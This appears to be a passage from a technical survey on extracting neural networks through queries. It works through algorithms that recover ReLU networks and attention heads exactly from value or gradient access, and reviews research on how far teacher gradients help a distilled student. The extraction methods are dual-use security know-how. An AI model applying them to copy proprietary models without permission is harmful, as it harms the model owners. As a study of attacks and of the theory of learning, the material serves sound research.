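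They suggest that gradient queries might save a factor of $d+1$ for piecewise linear functions, since each piece has $d+1$ coefficients, which take $d+1$ value queries or one gradient query to find. But they note that the pieces of a real network are not independent. A network with 20 hidden neurons whose weight vectors are linearly independent has $2^{20}$ (over a million) pieces, which all share the same 20 weight vectors. An algorithm that looks for the neurons can therefore skip nearly all of the pieces.

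### The theorem for two-layer networks

Milli and colleagues found such an algorithm for networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

with $h$ hidden neurons and no biases, where $A_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output weight. They assume that every $A_i$ has length one, that no two are parallel, and that all of them are linearly independent. The first two assumptions only fix how one writes the network down, because rescaling or merging neurons can satisfy them. Independence is a real restriction, and it requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons.

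With probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm finds a function identical to $f$ after $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries. Each query returns the value and the gradient. The bound does not depend on the input dimension $d$. With value queries alone, any method needs $\Omega(dh)$ queries.

Exact recovery takes at least $dh$ value queries or $h$ gradient queries. Let $z_i=w_iA_i$. At an input $x$ that isn't exactly on a boundary between pieces, the gradient is the sum of $z_i$ over the active neurons, and the output is the dot product of that sum with $x$. A value query therefore gives one linear equation in the $dh$ entries of the $z_i$, and a gradient query gives $d$ equations. With fewer than $dh$ equations, one can shift the $z_i$ slightly, without switching any neuron on or off at the queried inputs, and get a different network that gives all the same answers. The value that comes with each gradient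 adds no independent equation, because $f(x)=x\cdot\nabla f(x)$ in a network without biases.

### How the algorithm works

Each neuron is active on one side of the boundary $A_i\cdot x=0$ and inactive on the other. The gradient stays constant until the input crosses a boundary, and then it jumps by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$. The algorithm looks for these jumps:

1. Draw two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and move along the line $u+tv$ from $t=-l$ to $t=l$. If $l$ is large enough, this crosses every neuron's boundary once.
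2. Compare the gradients at the left end and the midpoint. If they differ, keep the left half, and otherwise keep the right half. Repeat until the interval is no longer than some small $\epsilon$.
3. Subtract the gradient at the left end of this interval from the gradient at the right end. The difference is $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$ for one neuron.
4. Start again just past this crossing, and continue until the search has found all $h$ neurons.
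5. Query the values at $h$ suitable inputs from a single piece and at their negatives, and solve $2h$ linear equations for the missing signs.

Step 2 relies on the vectors $A_i$ being linearly independent. If an interval contains several boundaries, the gradient changes across it by a sum of terms $\pm w_iA_i$. If the vectors were dependent, this sum could be zero, and the search would discard an interval that contains boundaries.

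Take $f(x)=2\max(x_1,0)-3\max(x_2,0)$ and the line $(t,\,1+t)$, with $t$ running from −3 to 4. Repeated halving leads to these queries:

| $t$ | Input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−3, −2) | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (2, −3) |
| −1.25 | (−1.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) |
| −0.375 | (−0.375, 0.625) | (0, −3) |

The gradients at −3 and 0.5 differ, so the search keeps the left half. The gradient is still zero at −1.25 but not at −0.375, so the first jump lies between them. There is one crossing in that interval, at $t=-1$, and the gradient changes by (0, −3) across it. Between −0.375 and 0.5 the gradient changes by (2, 0), because the other neuron switches at $t=0$. These four gradient queries are enough to recover both weight vectors, apart from their signs.

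The signs are uncertain because each jump fits two different neurons. At $t=-1$, $-3\max(x_2,0)$ switches on and $-3\max(-x_2,0)$ switches off, and either event changes the gradient by (0, −3). To decide between them, write the function as a combination of all the candidates:

$$f(x)=s_1\max(3x_2,0)+s_2\max(-3x_2,0)+s_3\max(2x_1,0)+s_4\max(-2x_1,0)$$

The network returns −1 at (1, 1) and −4 at (1, 2), so $3s_1+2s_3=-1$ and $6s_1+2s_3=-4$, which gives $s_1=-1$ and $s_3=1$. It returns 0 at both (−1, −1) and (−1, −2), so $s_2=s_4=0$. The result is $\max(2x_1,0)-\max(3x_2,0)$, which is the original function.

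The logarithm in the theorem comes from the halving. The line must be long enough to include every crossing, and $\epsilon$ must be small enough to separate any two of them. The proof sets $l=h^2$, but this bounds the chance of missing a crossing at $2/(\pi h)$, or about 6% for ten neurons, regardless of $\delta$. A length of order $h/\delta$ fixes this and adds only a few halvings. For 100 neurons, a 1% chance of failure and weight vectors at least 60 degrees from parallel, the paper's bounds then imply about 50 halvings per neuron, or about 5,000 gradient queries in total, compared with a minimum of 100.

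### Replacing gradients with values

Milli and colleagues also adapted their algorithm to use value queries by estimating each gradient with finite differences. Each estimate needs $d$ queries besides the one at the starting point, so the total rises to $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$.

The estimate is exact if all $d+1$ points lie in the same piece. At (−0.375, 0.625) the example network returns −1.875, and steps of 0.1 give the correct slopes of 0 and −3. A step of 0.5 along $x_1$ crosses a boundary to a point where the network returns −1.625, so the estimated slope is 0.5 instead of 0.

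This conversion turns any exact algorithm for ReLU networks that makes $N$ gradient queries into one that makes $(d+1)N$ value queries, as long as each step stays within its linear piece. For a network with one output, gradient access therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of at most $d+1$, at any depth. If recovering a network takes exponentially many value queries, it also takes exponentially many gradient queries unless $d$ is exponentially large.

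Estimating the full gradient at every halving uses more queries than necessary. In *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the first version of their extraction paper, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) search with only the slope along the line, which takes two value queries regardless of the number of inputs. When an interval contains a single crossing, they locate it without halving by extending the straight segment at each end until the two meet. In the example, the output is 0 to the left of the first crossing and $-3(1+t)$ to the right, so the segments meet at $t=-1$.

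The algorithm reads off the weight vectors only after this step, using a number of queries proportional to $d$ for each one. The total is $O(dh)$ when there are more inputs than hidden neurons, which removes the logarithm and matches the lower bound up to a constant.

A copier with gradient access can use value queries to locate where a line crosses $h$ boundaries, then make one gradient query in each of the $h+1$ pieces the line passes through. This gives the difference in gradient across every boundary, using one more gradient query than the minimum.

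### Queries saved and numbers received

Suppose a network has $d = 784$ inputs and $h = 100$ hidden neurons. Exact recovery takes at least 78,400 value queries or 100 gradient queries. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, so both methods need at least 78,400 numbers. Milli and colleagues' algorithm uses $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ numbers, which is more than the best value-only method needs. Recovery takes fewer gradient queries because each one returns 784 numbers, though each number is no more informative than the answer to a value query.

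The benefit of gradient queries therefore depends on what limits the copier. If the copier pays per query or can make only a limited number of them, gradients give an advantage of up to a factor of 784. If the amount of data returned is capped, the advantage disappears. If the limit is the teacher's computation, the advantage is a factor of about 390, because a gradient query takes about as much arithmetic as two value queries.

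### Precision and dependent neurons

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In the 100-neuron calculation above, the line extends to about $t=12{,}700$ and $\epsilon$ is about $2\times10^{-11}$. Near the end of the line, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are about $2\times10^{-12}$ apart, which leaves almost no room for rounding error. These are worst-case bounds, and small trained networks were easier to recover.

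Jagielski and colleagues ran their value-only algorithm on MNIST networks that returned 64-bit logits. For networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, the copy chose the same label as the original on every test image. With 128 neurons, agreement was 99.98%, but it fell to 80.69% when the researchers added very strong noise to the images. They traced the errors to finite differences, which gave a wrong slope about once in 10,000 estimates. One wrong weight makes the neuron's bias wrong too, which affects every output the neuron contributes to. Gradient queries would avoid this source of error, but not rounding in the gradients.

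*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) removed the requirement that the weight vectors be independent. Its algorithm recovers two-layer networks with biases and any number of hidden neurons from $O(h\log(1/\delta)+hd)$ value queries. Here $\delta$ measures how far the network is from a degenerate arrangement, such as two neurons that share a boundary. Such arrangements are so rare that a tiny random change to the weights almost always removes them.

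Their method doesn't need to know which side of its boundary a neuron is active on. For any number $z$, $\max(z,0)-\max(-z,0)=z$, so choosing the wrong side leaves only a linear error. If the copier of the example network guesses $-3\max(-x_2,0)$ for the second neuron, the remaining error is $-3x_2$. After finding all the neurons, the algorithm fits one linear function to the total remaining error. This takes $d+1$ value queries, or a single gradient query.

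*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) does not need these conditions, but it guarantees only an approximate copy. The copy's squared error is small on average over Gaussian inputs, and the copy may have a different number of neurons from the original.

### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a jump in the gradient gives the direction in which one neuron's input grows fastest. That direction depends on the weights of all the layers below as well as the neuron's own, so the copier can no longer read the neuron's weights directly from the jump. Inactive neurons in the layer below contribute nothing, so the copier needs several points on the same boundary, with different neurons active, to recover all of the neuron's weights.

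Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, use the shape of the boundaries to work out which layer each neuron is in. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary that runs through the whole input space, while a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. When the two neurons are in adjacent layers, the weight between them can be computed from the size of the bend. Rolnick and Körding prove that if the boundaries of every connected pair of neurons intersect, the boundaries almost always determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons.

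Rolnick and Körding expect the first layer to take $O(dM\log n_1)$ value queries, where $M$ is the total number of neurons and $n_1$ is the number in the first layer. The factor $d$ comes from fitting a flat surface to each boundary point. One gradient on each side of the boundary gives that surface, so gradient access would remove this factor. The copier would still have to find where the boundaries meet. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of two-, three- and four-layer networks, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. They note that adding noise to the outputs defeats the method.

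Some weights cannot be recovered from either output or gradient queries. If a neuron is always inactive when a neuron in the layer below is active, a small change to the weight between them does not affect any output or input gradient. A copy can still compute exactly the same function, because any nearby value of that weight gives the same outputs.

Daniely and Granot proved that a polynomial number of value queries is enough to recover a network with two hidden layers. Their proof requires that the first hidden layer be no wider than the input, and that a change in any one first-layer neuron's output always change the network's output. Their algorithm identifies the first-layer boundaries by checking that they stay straight where they cross other boundaries. It then works out which input produces any desired first-layer output, so it can query the rest of the network as a network with one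 hidden layer.

Milli and colleagues asked whether roughly $kh$ gradient queries, ignoring logarithms, could recover a network with $k$ layers of $h$ neurons. That is too few when $h$ is much larger than the input dimension $d$, because the network has about $kh^2$ weights and each gradient query gives at most $d+1$ equations. Recovery therefore takes at least about $kh^2/d$ queries. When $h$ and $d$ are similar, this bound doesn't rule out $kh$ queries. Later theorems give guarantees for value queries and leave the question open.

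Some networks can't be recovered efficiently by any method. Jagielski and colleagues construct ReLU networks of width $3k$ that return zero everywhere except in a small box, which occupies a fraction $256^{-k}$ of the input space. Finding the box can take $256^k$ value queries, or more than four billion for a network of width 12. Gradients don't help, because the gradient outside the box is also zero.

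A milder version of this problem occurs in trained networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers when queries return only labels. Some neurons are active for practically every random input, and finding an input that switches them off can take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth. Earlier work had claimed a polynomial number. Missing these neurons causes errors in later layers even with unlimited precision, although the paper also gives an algorithm that handles them. A neuron that never switches produces no jump in the gradient, so a search for jumps would miss it too.

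The number of queries also depends on the activation function. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a trainable slope instead of setting them to zero. Given the raw outputs, its attack works layer by layer and uses a polynomial number of queries. Once it has found a point on a neuron's boundary, it recovers that neuron's weight vector with $4m-1$ value queries, where $m$ is the width of the layer below.

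In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave an extraction program more than gradient access, letting it also use hidden activations and even the original network's parameters. On their largest synthetic network, the program recovered between 51 and 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer across eight runs when the activation was Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small fixed slope for negative inputs. With ordinary ReLU, it recovered none. A likely reason is that a Leaky ReLU neuron passes some signal on both sides of its boundary, while an inactive ReLU neuron blocks it.

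The strongest guarantee for deeper networks, from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Overparameterization*, applies when the activation is a power $t^k$ instead of the ReLU, with $k$ even and at least 4. It also requires nonnegative weights after the first layer, no biases, layers that never get wider, and several conditions that keep the neurons distinguishable. The network is then a polynomial of degree $q=k^{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Fitting it as an arbitrary polynomial takes on the order of $d^{\,q}$ values, which is $d^{64}$ for $k=4$ and $L=4$. Their algorithm recovers all the parameters to any fixed accuracy with an exponent that grows only like $L^2$.

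Tang and colleagues use only value queries, from which they compute exact derivatives. Along any line the network is a polynomial of degree at most $q$ in one variable, so $q+1$ values determine it and its slope. A full gradient takes $qd+1$ values, because the $d$ lines, one per coordinate, share their starting point. Gradient queries could therefore lower the exponent of $d$ in the query count by at most one.

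### Attention

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) recover a single attention head exactly from $d^2+d$ value queries, where each token is a vector of $d$ numbers. The head has a matrix $W$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector $v$, which determines what each token contributes. A one-token input $x$ returns $x\cdot v$, so $d$ queries reveal $v$. For the two tokens $q+u$ and $q$, the output is

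$$f=q\cdot v+\alpha\,(u\cdot v),\qquad \alpha=\sigma(u\cdot Wq)$$

Once $v$ is known, the output gives $\alpha$, and inverting the sigmoid gives one linear equation for the vector $Wq$. Repeating this with $d$ different choices of $u$ determines $Wq$, which is one column of $W$ when $q$ is a unit vector along an axis.

A gradient query gives the whole column at once. The derivative of the output with respect to the first token is

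$$\alpha\,v+\alpha(1-\alpha)(u\cdot v)\,Wq$$

and everything in it except $Wq$ is already known. One gradient query reveals $v$ and $d$ more reveal $W$, for a total of $d+1$ instead of $d^2+d$. The saving is again a factor of $d$.

With several heads, the parameters are no longer unique. If two heads have the same $W$, for example, the output depends only on the sum of their $v$ vectors. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore recover a version of the network with such heads merged. They query sequences that contain one altered token and a varying number of copies of another, and separate the heads by how the output changes with the number of copies. This takes exactly $4Hd^2-2H+1$ value queries for $H$ merged heads. With 12 heads and $d=64$, recovering the 49,920 unknown numbers takes 196,585 queries, or about four per unknown.

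Kim and Kim extend the result to a one-layer Transformer under further conditions. Their method also tolerates small output errors, but the resulting parameter error depends on the model, and no single bound covers every pair of distinct heads. Both attention results assume the copier can submit arbitrary vectors as tokens, whereas a text interface accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

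## When does adding gradient data fail to improve a student?

Adding gradient data can leave a distilled student no better, or make it worse. Such a student usually reduces a loss on a fixed set of inputs, whereas the algorithms that recover a network exactly choose each query based on earlier answers and then solve for the weights. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates when gradient data fails to help one simple kind of student.

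### A student with a frozen first layer

The student is a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{p} w_l\,\sigma(a_l\cdot x)$$

The vectors $a_l$ are random and fixed, so training changes only the $p$ output weights $w_l$. The function $\sigma$ can be any common activation function. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The teacher is $\varphi(\theta\cdot x)$, where $\theta$ is a vector of length about one. This is called a single-index model because the output depends only on how far $x$ lies along the direction of $\theta$.

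At each of $n$ training inputs, the student receives the teacher's value and its derivatives along $k$ random directions, which are the same for every input and unrelated to $\theta$. The loss adds up the squared errors in values and derivatives, plus a small penalty on large weights. The theory covers the limit in which $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow in proportion while $k$ stays fixed.

The student's output is linear in the weights $w_l$, and so is its derivative along a direction $v$, which equals $\sum_l w_l\,\sigma'(a_l\cdot x)(a_l\cdot v)$. Training therefore means solving, as nearly as possible, a system in $p$ unknowns with $n$ equations from the values and $kn$ from the derivatives.

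### Double descent

With values alone and $p<n$, the student cannot satisfy every equation, so it fits them only approximately. At $p=n$ there is usually exactly one solution, which may require very large weights. When $p>n$ there are many solutions, and the penalty leads to one with small weights. As $p$ grows, the error on new inputs falls, rises to a peak near $p=n$, and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

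Suppose a student has one feature and one training input. The feature's value at that input is 0.1 and the teacher's output is 1, so the weight has to be 10, and the student returns 10 on any input where the feature's value is 1. If the student also has a second feature, whose value at the training input is 1, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.10 and 0.99.

Now suppose the two-feature student must also match a derivative, which is 1.5 for the teacher and 0.2 and 1.9 for the two features. The two weights must then satisfy two equations, and the only solution is −40 and 5. The added derivative is correct, but matching it removes the freedom that had kept the weights small.

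Fisher and colleagues' main finding is that, in general, derivative data moves the error peak from $p=n$ to $p=(k+1)n$, where $p$ is the number of weights, $n$ the number of training inputs, and $k$ the number of projected derivatives at each input. Each derivative acts like one more data point. With 1,000 training inputs and one derivative at each, the peak moves from 1,000 weights to 2,000. A student with 1,000 weights therefore gains a lot from the derivatives, but one with 2,000 does better without them. A stronger penalty on the weights flattens both peaks.

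### Which students gain

Away from the peaks, training on derivatives improves value prediction mostly when the student is small relative to the data. Fisher and colleagues found that, in heavily overparameterised models, adding derivatives never beat training on values alone, and in their main illustration it made value prediction worse. In another comparison, with ten training inputs per input dimension, they varied the penalty and found that the lowest value error was about the same with and without derivatives.

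Training on derivatives can also make a student worse at predicting them. With a weak penalty, this happens when the student has somewhat more weights than training inputs, because the shifted peak affects the errors in both values and derivatives. For $\varphi(t)=\arctan t+1/\cosh t$, derivative data helps again in much larger students. For $\varphi(t)=\arctan t$, very large students with plenty of data still predict derivatives better when trained on values alone, whether or not the data contain noise.

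In this limit, the student can learn only the straight-line part of $\varphi$ because its first layer is frozen, and the rest acts like noise. For example, $\varphi(t)=t+t^2$ has variance 3 over standard normal inputs, and the best straight-line fit, $1+t$, leaves a mean squared error of 2. Adding derivative data cannot reduce that error. In the arctan case, the derivative $1/(1+t^2)$ is symmetric about zero and has no straight-line trend, so it acts like a constant plus noise for the student.

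In Fisher and colleagues' analysis, students large enough to fit noisy values and derivatives exactly could still reach the lowest error, provided the noise was moderate. But Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved that the error of the smoothest functions that fit noisy data exactly stays above a positive constant, however large the sample. Their theorem keeps the input dimension fixed, while Fisher and colleagues let it grow with the data.

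A teacher network normally returns exact outputs, so noise is mainly a concern when its owner adds it or when the copier estimates derivatives by finite differences. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) points out that dividing by the step size amplifies any noise in the values. For example, noise of 0.01 and a step of 0.1 give slope errors of about 0.1.

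### When a derivative costs as much as a value

The comparisons so far did not count derivatives as extra data. Fisher and colleagues also compared students given equal amounts of data, counting each directional derivative the same as a value. For $d=100$, the total was 850, enough for 850 inputs with values alone, 425 with a value and one derivative each, about 283 with two derivatives, or about 212 with three.

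Large students predicted values best when the whole budget went to values. Training on one derivative per input clearly helped small students predict derivatives, but adding a second and third began to hurt at slightly larger sizes. In the largest students, training on derivatives only made very large errors in the predicted derivatives less likely.

This comparison is right for a copier who estimates derivatives by finite differences. It underrates gradient queries, which return all $d$ derivatives for about as much arithmetic as computing two values. With the arithmetic needed for 850 values, the copier could get 100 derivatives at each of about 425 inputs.

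### How far the result carries

Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, because it relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and assumes that certain random quantities converge to their averages. But the predicted error curves agree with averages over 1,000 simulations at $d=100$, and the agreement improves as $d$ rises from 200 to 2,000. Because the training problem is convex, Fisher and colleagues expect that a full proof is possible. There is more doubt about how closely a real student resembles the one in this analysis.

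Czarnecki and colleagues found the opposite in 2017 for overparameterised students. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on functions of two variables, and reported that gradients helped most with little data but still helped with 10,000 examples. Fisher and colleagues point out that two inputs are far from the high-dimensional limit they study. They add that many scientific applications have far fewer samples than input dimensions.

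The choice of derivatives also limits the result. With $k$ fixed and $d$ growing, the student sees a vanishing share of each gradient. The derivative along $v$ is

$$v\cdot\nabla\varphi(\theta\cdot x)=\varphi'(\theta\cdot x)\,(v\cdot\theta)$$

and since $v$ is the same for all inputs, so is the factor $v\cdot\theta$. Apart from this constant, each derivative is a number that depends on the input only through $\theta\cdot x$, just like a value. It is no wonder that it counts as one more data point. Drawing new directions for each input would measure $\theta$ from many sides. The random projections of Czarnecki and colleagues mix outputs instead of inputs, so for a network with a single output one projection already gives the entire gradient.

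When the directions are fixed, the error also varies with how well they happen to line up with $\theta$, and this variation does not average out even in the limit.

A random direction of length one is worse still, because its typical overlap with $\theta$ is only $1/\sqrt d$. Fisher and colleagues' simulations show that the derivative term then loses all influence on value prediction as $d$ grows, so their theory uses directions of length about $\sqrt d$. They cite work on neural operators that reports better generalisation when the directions are those along which the teacher's gradients are largest on average. For a single-index teacher, this method would choose $\theta$ itself.

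### One gradient reveals the direction

A copier that sees the full gradient can find $\theta$ without training. Every gradient of the teacher is $\varphi'(\theta\cdot x)\,\theta$, a multiple of $\theta$, so one nonzero gradient gives the direction. For $\varphi(t)=t+t^2$, $\theta=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(1,1)$, the gradient is $(2.28,\,3.04)$. Dividing by its length, 3.8, gives $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The sign of $\theta$ is still unknown, but reflecting $\varphi$ compensates for a wrong choice. The copier then only has to learn a function of one variable, for example by querying points along $\theta$, and it avoids the error of at least 2 that every frozen-feature student makes.

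Training on values alone takes many more samples, and the number depends on the student. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) gives the standard result that methods with frozen features need at least on the order of $d^q$ random samples to learn polynomials of degree $q$ in $d$ inputs, which is about a million for a quadratic with 1,000 inputs. Students that train their first layer can do better. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives the usual figures as $d^s$ or $d^{s/2}$, where $s$ is the degree of the first term in the expansion of $\varphi$ in Hermite polynomials, which suit normal inputs. If $\varphi$ has a straight-line trend, $s=1$. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) discusses signs that gradient descent can learn even a harder case from a number of samples proportional to $d$ if it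 reuses them.

Gradients give a smaller advantage when the copier can choose value queries freely. Finite differences can then find the direction with $d+1$ value queries for any $s$, as long as the slope at the chosen point isn't zero. Gradients therefore save a factor of about $d$, as in exact recovery. The larger ratios apply only to students that have to learn from random inputs.

Most teachers worth copying depend on more than one direction. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reviews methods for the broader class $g(Lx)$, where $L$ is a matrix with $r$ rows. Every gradient is a linear combination of those rows, so finding the space they span takes at least $r$ gradient queries. The two-layer networks of the previous section belong to this class, with one row for each hidden neuron. When $r$ is close to $d$, finding the directions has little benefit.

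### Students that train their first layer

A simple case shows how ordinary training could use a gradient. Let the teacher be a single ReLU neuron with weight vector $w^*$ and the student another with weight vector $w$, and take one input $x$ at which both are active. The gradients of the two losses with respect to $w$ are

$$\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\big((w-w^*)\cdot x\big)^2=\big((w-w^*)\cdot x\big)\,x,\qquad \nabla_w\,\tfrac12\|w-w^*\|^2=w-w^*$$

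The value loss, on the left, can correct the student's weights only along $x$, while the slope loss corrects all $d$ weights and, with a step size of 1, makes them equal to the teacher's in one step.

In *Sobolev acceleration for neural networks*, Lyu and Son (2025) analysed training in this setting, with the loss averaged over normally distributed inputs. For a single neuron, they proved that adding the slope loss makes the training problem better conditioned, so the error shrinks at more even rates in different directions. If the student's starting weights are closer to the teacher's weights than zero is, the student converges with or without the slope loss, but faster with it.

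The result for several neurons is weaker. It assumes that the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and that the student starts from a special symmetric arrangement. Adding slopes then doubles the speed of convergence in every direction close to the solution, but so would doubling the value loss or the step size.

These theorems average over all inputs, which amounts to having unlimited data, so they describe the speed of training and not the number of samples needed. Oh and colleagues did find lower test errors with derivatives in experiments on a function of two variables, repeated 50 times for each of five activation functions. Fisher and colleagues propose, as future work, extending their error calculation to students with a trained first layer, starting with a student whose first layer takes one large gradient step. That extension would address data efficiency directly.

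### What statistics says about derivative data

Statisticians have studied the same question for regression, which here means estimating an unknown smooth function from noisy measurements. Hall and Yatchew (2007), in *Nonparametric estimation when data on derivatives are available*, showed that derivatives can reduce the effective number of input dimensions. To estimate a function at a point, one normally averages nearby measurements. If the slope along $x_1$ is known, one can also use measurements far away along $x_1$, after adding the change that the slopes predict between the two points. The measurements then need to be close only in the other inputs.

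The benefit of gradient data can be small. According to *Nonparametric Estimation via Partial Derivatives* (Dai, 2022), when Hall and Yatchew's method has first derivatives for all but one of $d$ inputs, its squared error falls like $n^{-2m/(2m+d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $m$ measures smoothness. The standard rate without derivatives has $d$ in place of $d-1$. With ten inputs and $m=2$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 1,800 times as much data with derivatives and 3,200 times as much without them.

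Dai obtained better rates for functions whose mixed derivatives are also well behaved. If the function is a sum of one-variable functions, full gradients improve the optimal rate from $n^{-2m/(2m+1)}$ to $n^{-1}$, the rate for estimating a single number. With $m=2$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes 10 times as much data instead of about 18. If the function has ten inputs that all interact, the exponent improves only from 0.8 to 0.83, but gradients also remove a factor of $(\log n)^{7.2}$, which is large for any realistic sample.

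*Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) studies kernel regression on $n$ values and $m$ gradients, where $m$ and $n$ can differ. Like a random-feature model, kernel regression fits only the weights of fixed features. With enough gradients, the typical error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. Gradients determine a function up to an additive constant, so only that constant remains to be estimated from the values. Past a threshold, adding more gradients no longer improves the rate.

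The threshold is more than $n^2$ gradients. Below it, the error bound is $n^{-1/4}m^{-(1-r)/8}$, where $r=d/(2(s-1))$ and $s$ is now the function's smoothness. A gradient query returns one value and one gradient, so $m=n$. For ten inputs and $s=11$, the bound then falls like $n^{-0.31}$, which is slower than the standard rate of $n^{-0.34}$ for values alone. It is also slower for every other $d$ and $s$ that the theorem allows. The bound therefore doesn't show that gradient queries help, but they still might, because the true error may be lower than the bound. In the ten-input example with 100 values, ignoring constants, it would take more than 1,000 gradients for the bound to beat the value-only rate and 100 million to reach the threshold.

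Brogat-Motte and colleagues also ran simulations on a function of two variables. As predicted, the error fell as they added gradients and then levelled off, but it levelled off at similar numbers of gradients for different $n$, which the theory does not predict. All these rates are for noisy data, so a copier who receives exact outputs may do better, with or without gradients.

*Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of ReLU networks that map functions to functions. The derivatives in its loss are with respect to position in the output function, so they differ from a teacher's input gradients. The bound on the squared error shrinks like an inverse power of $\log n/\log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. When that power is 2, going from a million samples to a billion reduces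 the bound by a factor of about 1.7, ignoring a slower-growing correction. The rate is the same with and without derivatives in the loss, but training with them also guarantees accurate derivatives.

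## How much training data has Jacobian matching saved in distillation?

The theory leaves open how much an ordinary neural network student gains from its teacher's derivatives. Experiments measure this more directly by training students with and without them. The data saved is the number of extra inputs a student without derivatives would need to reach the same score. The clearest figures come from a 2018 test on small photographs. Jacobian matching saved about half the images when there were five or ten per class, but made the student worse when there were 500 per class.

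### Simple functions and Atari games

In 2017, Czarnecki and colleagues began with seven two-variable functions used to benchmark optimisation methods. They sampled 20, 100 or 10,000 points at random, trained networks with and without the gradients at those points, and measured the squared error on 10,000 new points. On six of the seven functions, training with gradients reduced the error by orders of magnitude.

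They don't state how much extra data would have had the same effect, but a rough estimate is possible. When $n$ points determine a piecewise linear fit to a smooth function of two variables, the squared error falls roughly like $1/n^2$, so a hundredfold reduction would take about ten times as many points. A value and its gradient together contain three numbers, so by this estimate gradients would have been worthwhile even if each derivative had been as hard to obtain as a value.

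The exception was Ackley's function, a broad bowl covered in small bumps. On the square that Czarnecki and colleagues used, the bowl varies in height by about 12.6 and the bumps by only about 2.4. But the bumps are steeper, with slopes of up to 5.8 along either axis, while the bowl's slope never exceeds 2.8. A value therefore mostly reflects the bowl, whereas a gradient often reflects the nearest bump. There are about 100 bumps, so 20 training points miss most of them, and the gradients at those points are little help in predicting the function elsewhere. The student without gradients did better with little data, but gradients helped once there were enough points to capture the bumps.

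Czarnecki and colleagues also copied agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each teacher took four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels and returned a probability for each of three to six actions. The students had two convolutional layers instead of three, and 256 units instead of 512 in the next layer. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of each teacher's play, trained students on part of them, and tested the students on frames from other episodes.

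This experiment measured the student's fidelity to the teacher and used no true labels. The two scores were how often their most probable actions differed and how far apart their action probabilities were. Students that also matched random projections of the gradients were closer to the teacher in all three games, especially with few training frames. Czarnecki and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline is unlikely to explain the result. The difference was small in Pong, where the choice of action rarely matters. The teacher gives every action about the same probability until the ball comes near, which leaves little to copy. The paper reports curves of test error during training but doesn't convert them into a number of frames saved.

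Gradients added much less in a larger test in the same paper. The test used a small helper network to predict a bigger network's loss from the activations at one of the bigger network's hidden layers. The bigger network's early layers then learned only from the helper's gradient, instead of waiting for full backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, the bigger network reached 88.5% accuracy when the helper learned from gradients alone, 93.2% when it learned from loss values alone, and 93.5% when it learned from both. On ImageNet, adding gradients to the values raised the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses from 86.9% to 87.4%.

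### Images saved on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret varied the amount of data more finely. Their teacher was a nine-layer classifier with 64.78% test accuracy, trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set, which has 500 images in each of 100 classes. The students had four layers and were trained on between 1 and 500 images per class.

The table gives the students' test accuracy with and without the Jacobian loss. The "equivalent" columns give the estimated number of images per class that a student without the Jacobian loss would need to reach the same accuracy. These estimates are interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the training set sizes that Srinivas and Fleuret tested.

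| Images per class | Labels and outputs | With Jacobians added | Equivalent images | Outputs only | With Jacobians added | Equivalent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.13% | 13.78% | 1.2 | 10.73% | 13.09% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 26.97% | 33.39% | 9.5 | 28.56% | 33.31% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 33.92% | 39.55% | 21 | 33.60% | 38.16% | 18 |
| 50 | 46.47% | 49.49% | 80 | 45.73% | 47.79% | 69 |
| 100 | 50.92% | 52.43% | 153 | 50.15% | 50.06% | 99 |
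| 500 | 56.65% | 54.57% | 279 | 56.59% | 51.33% | 134 |

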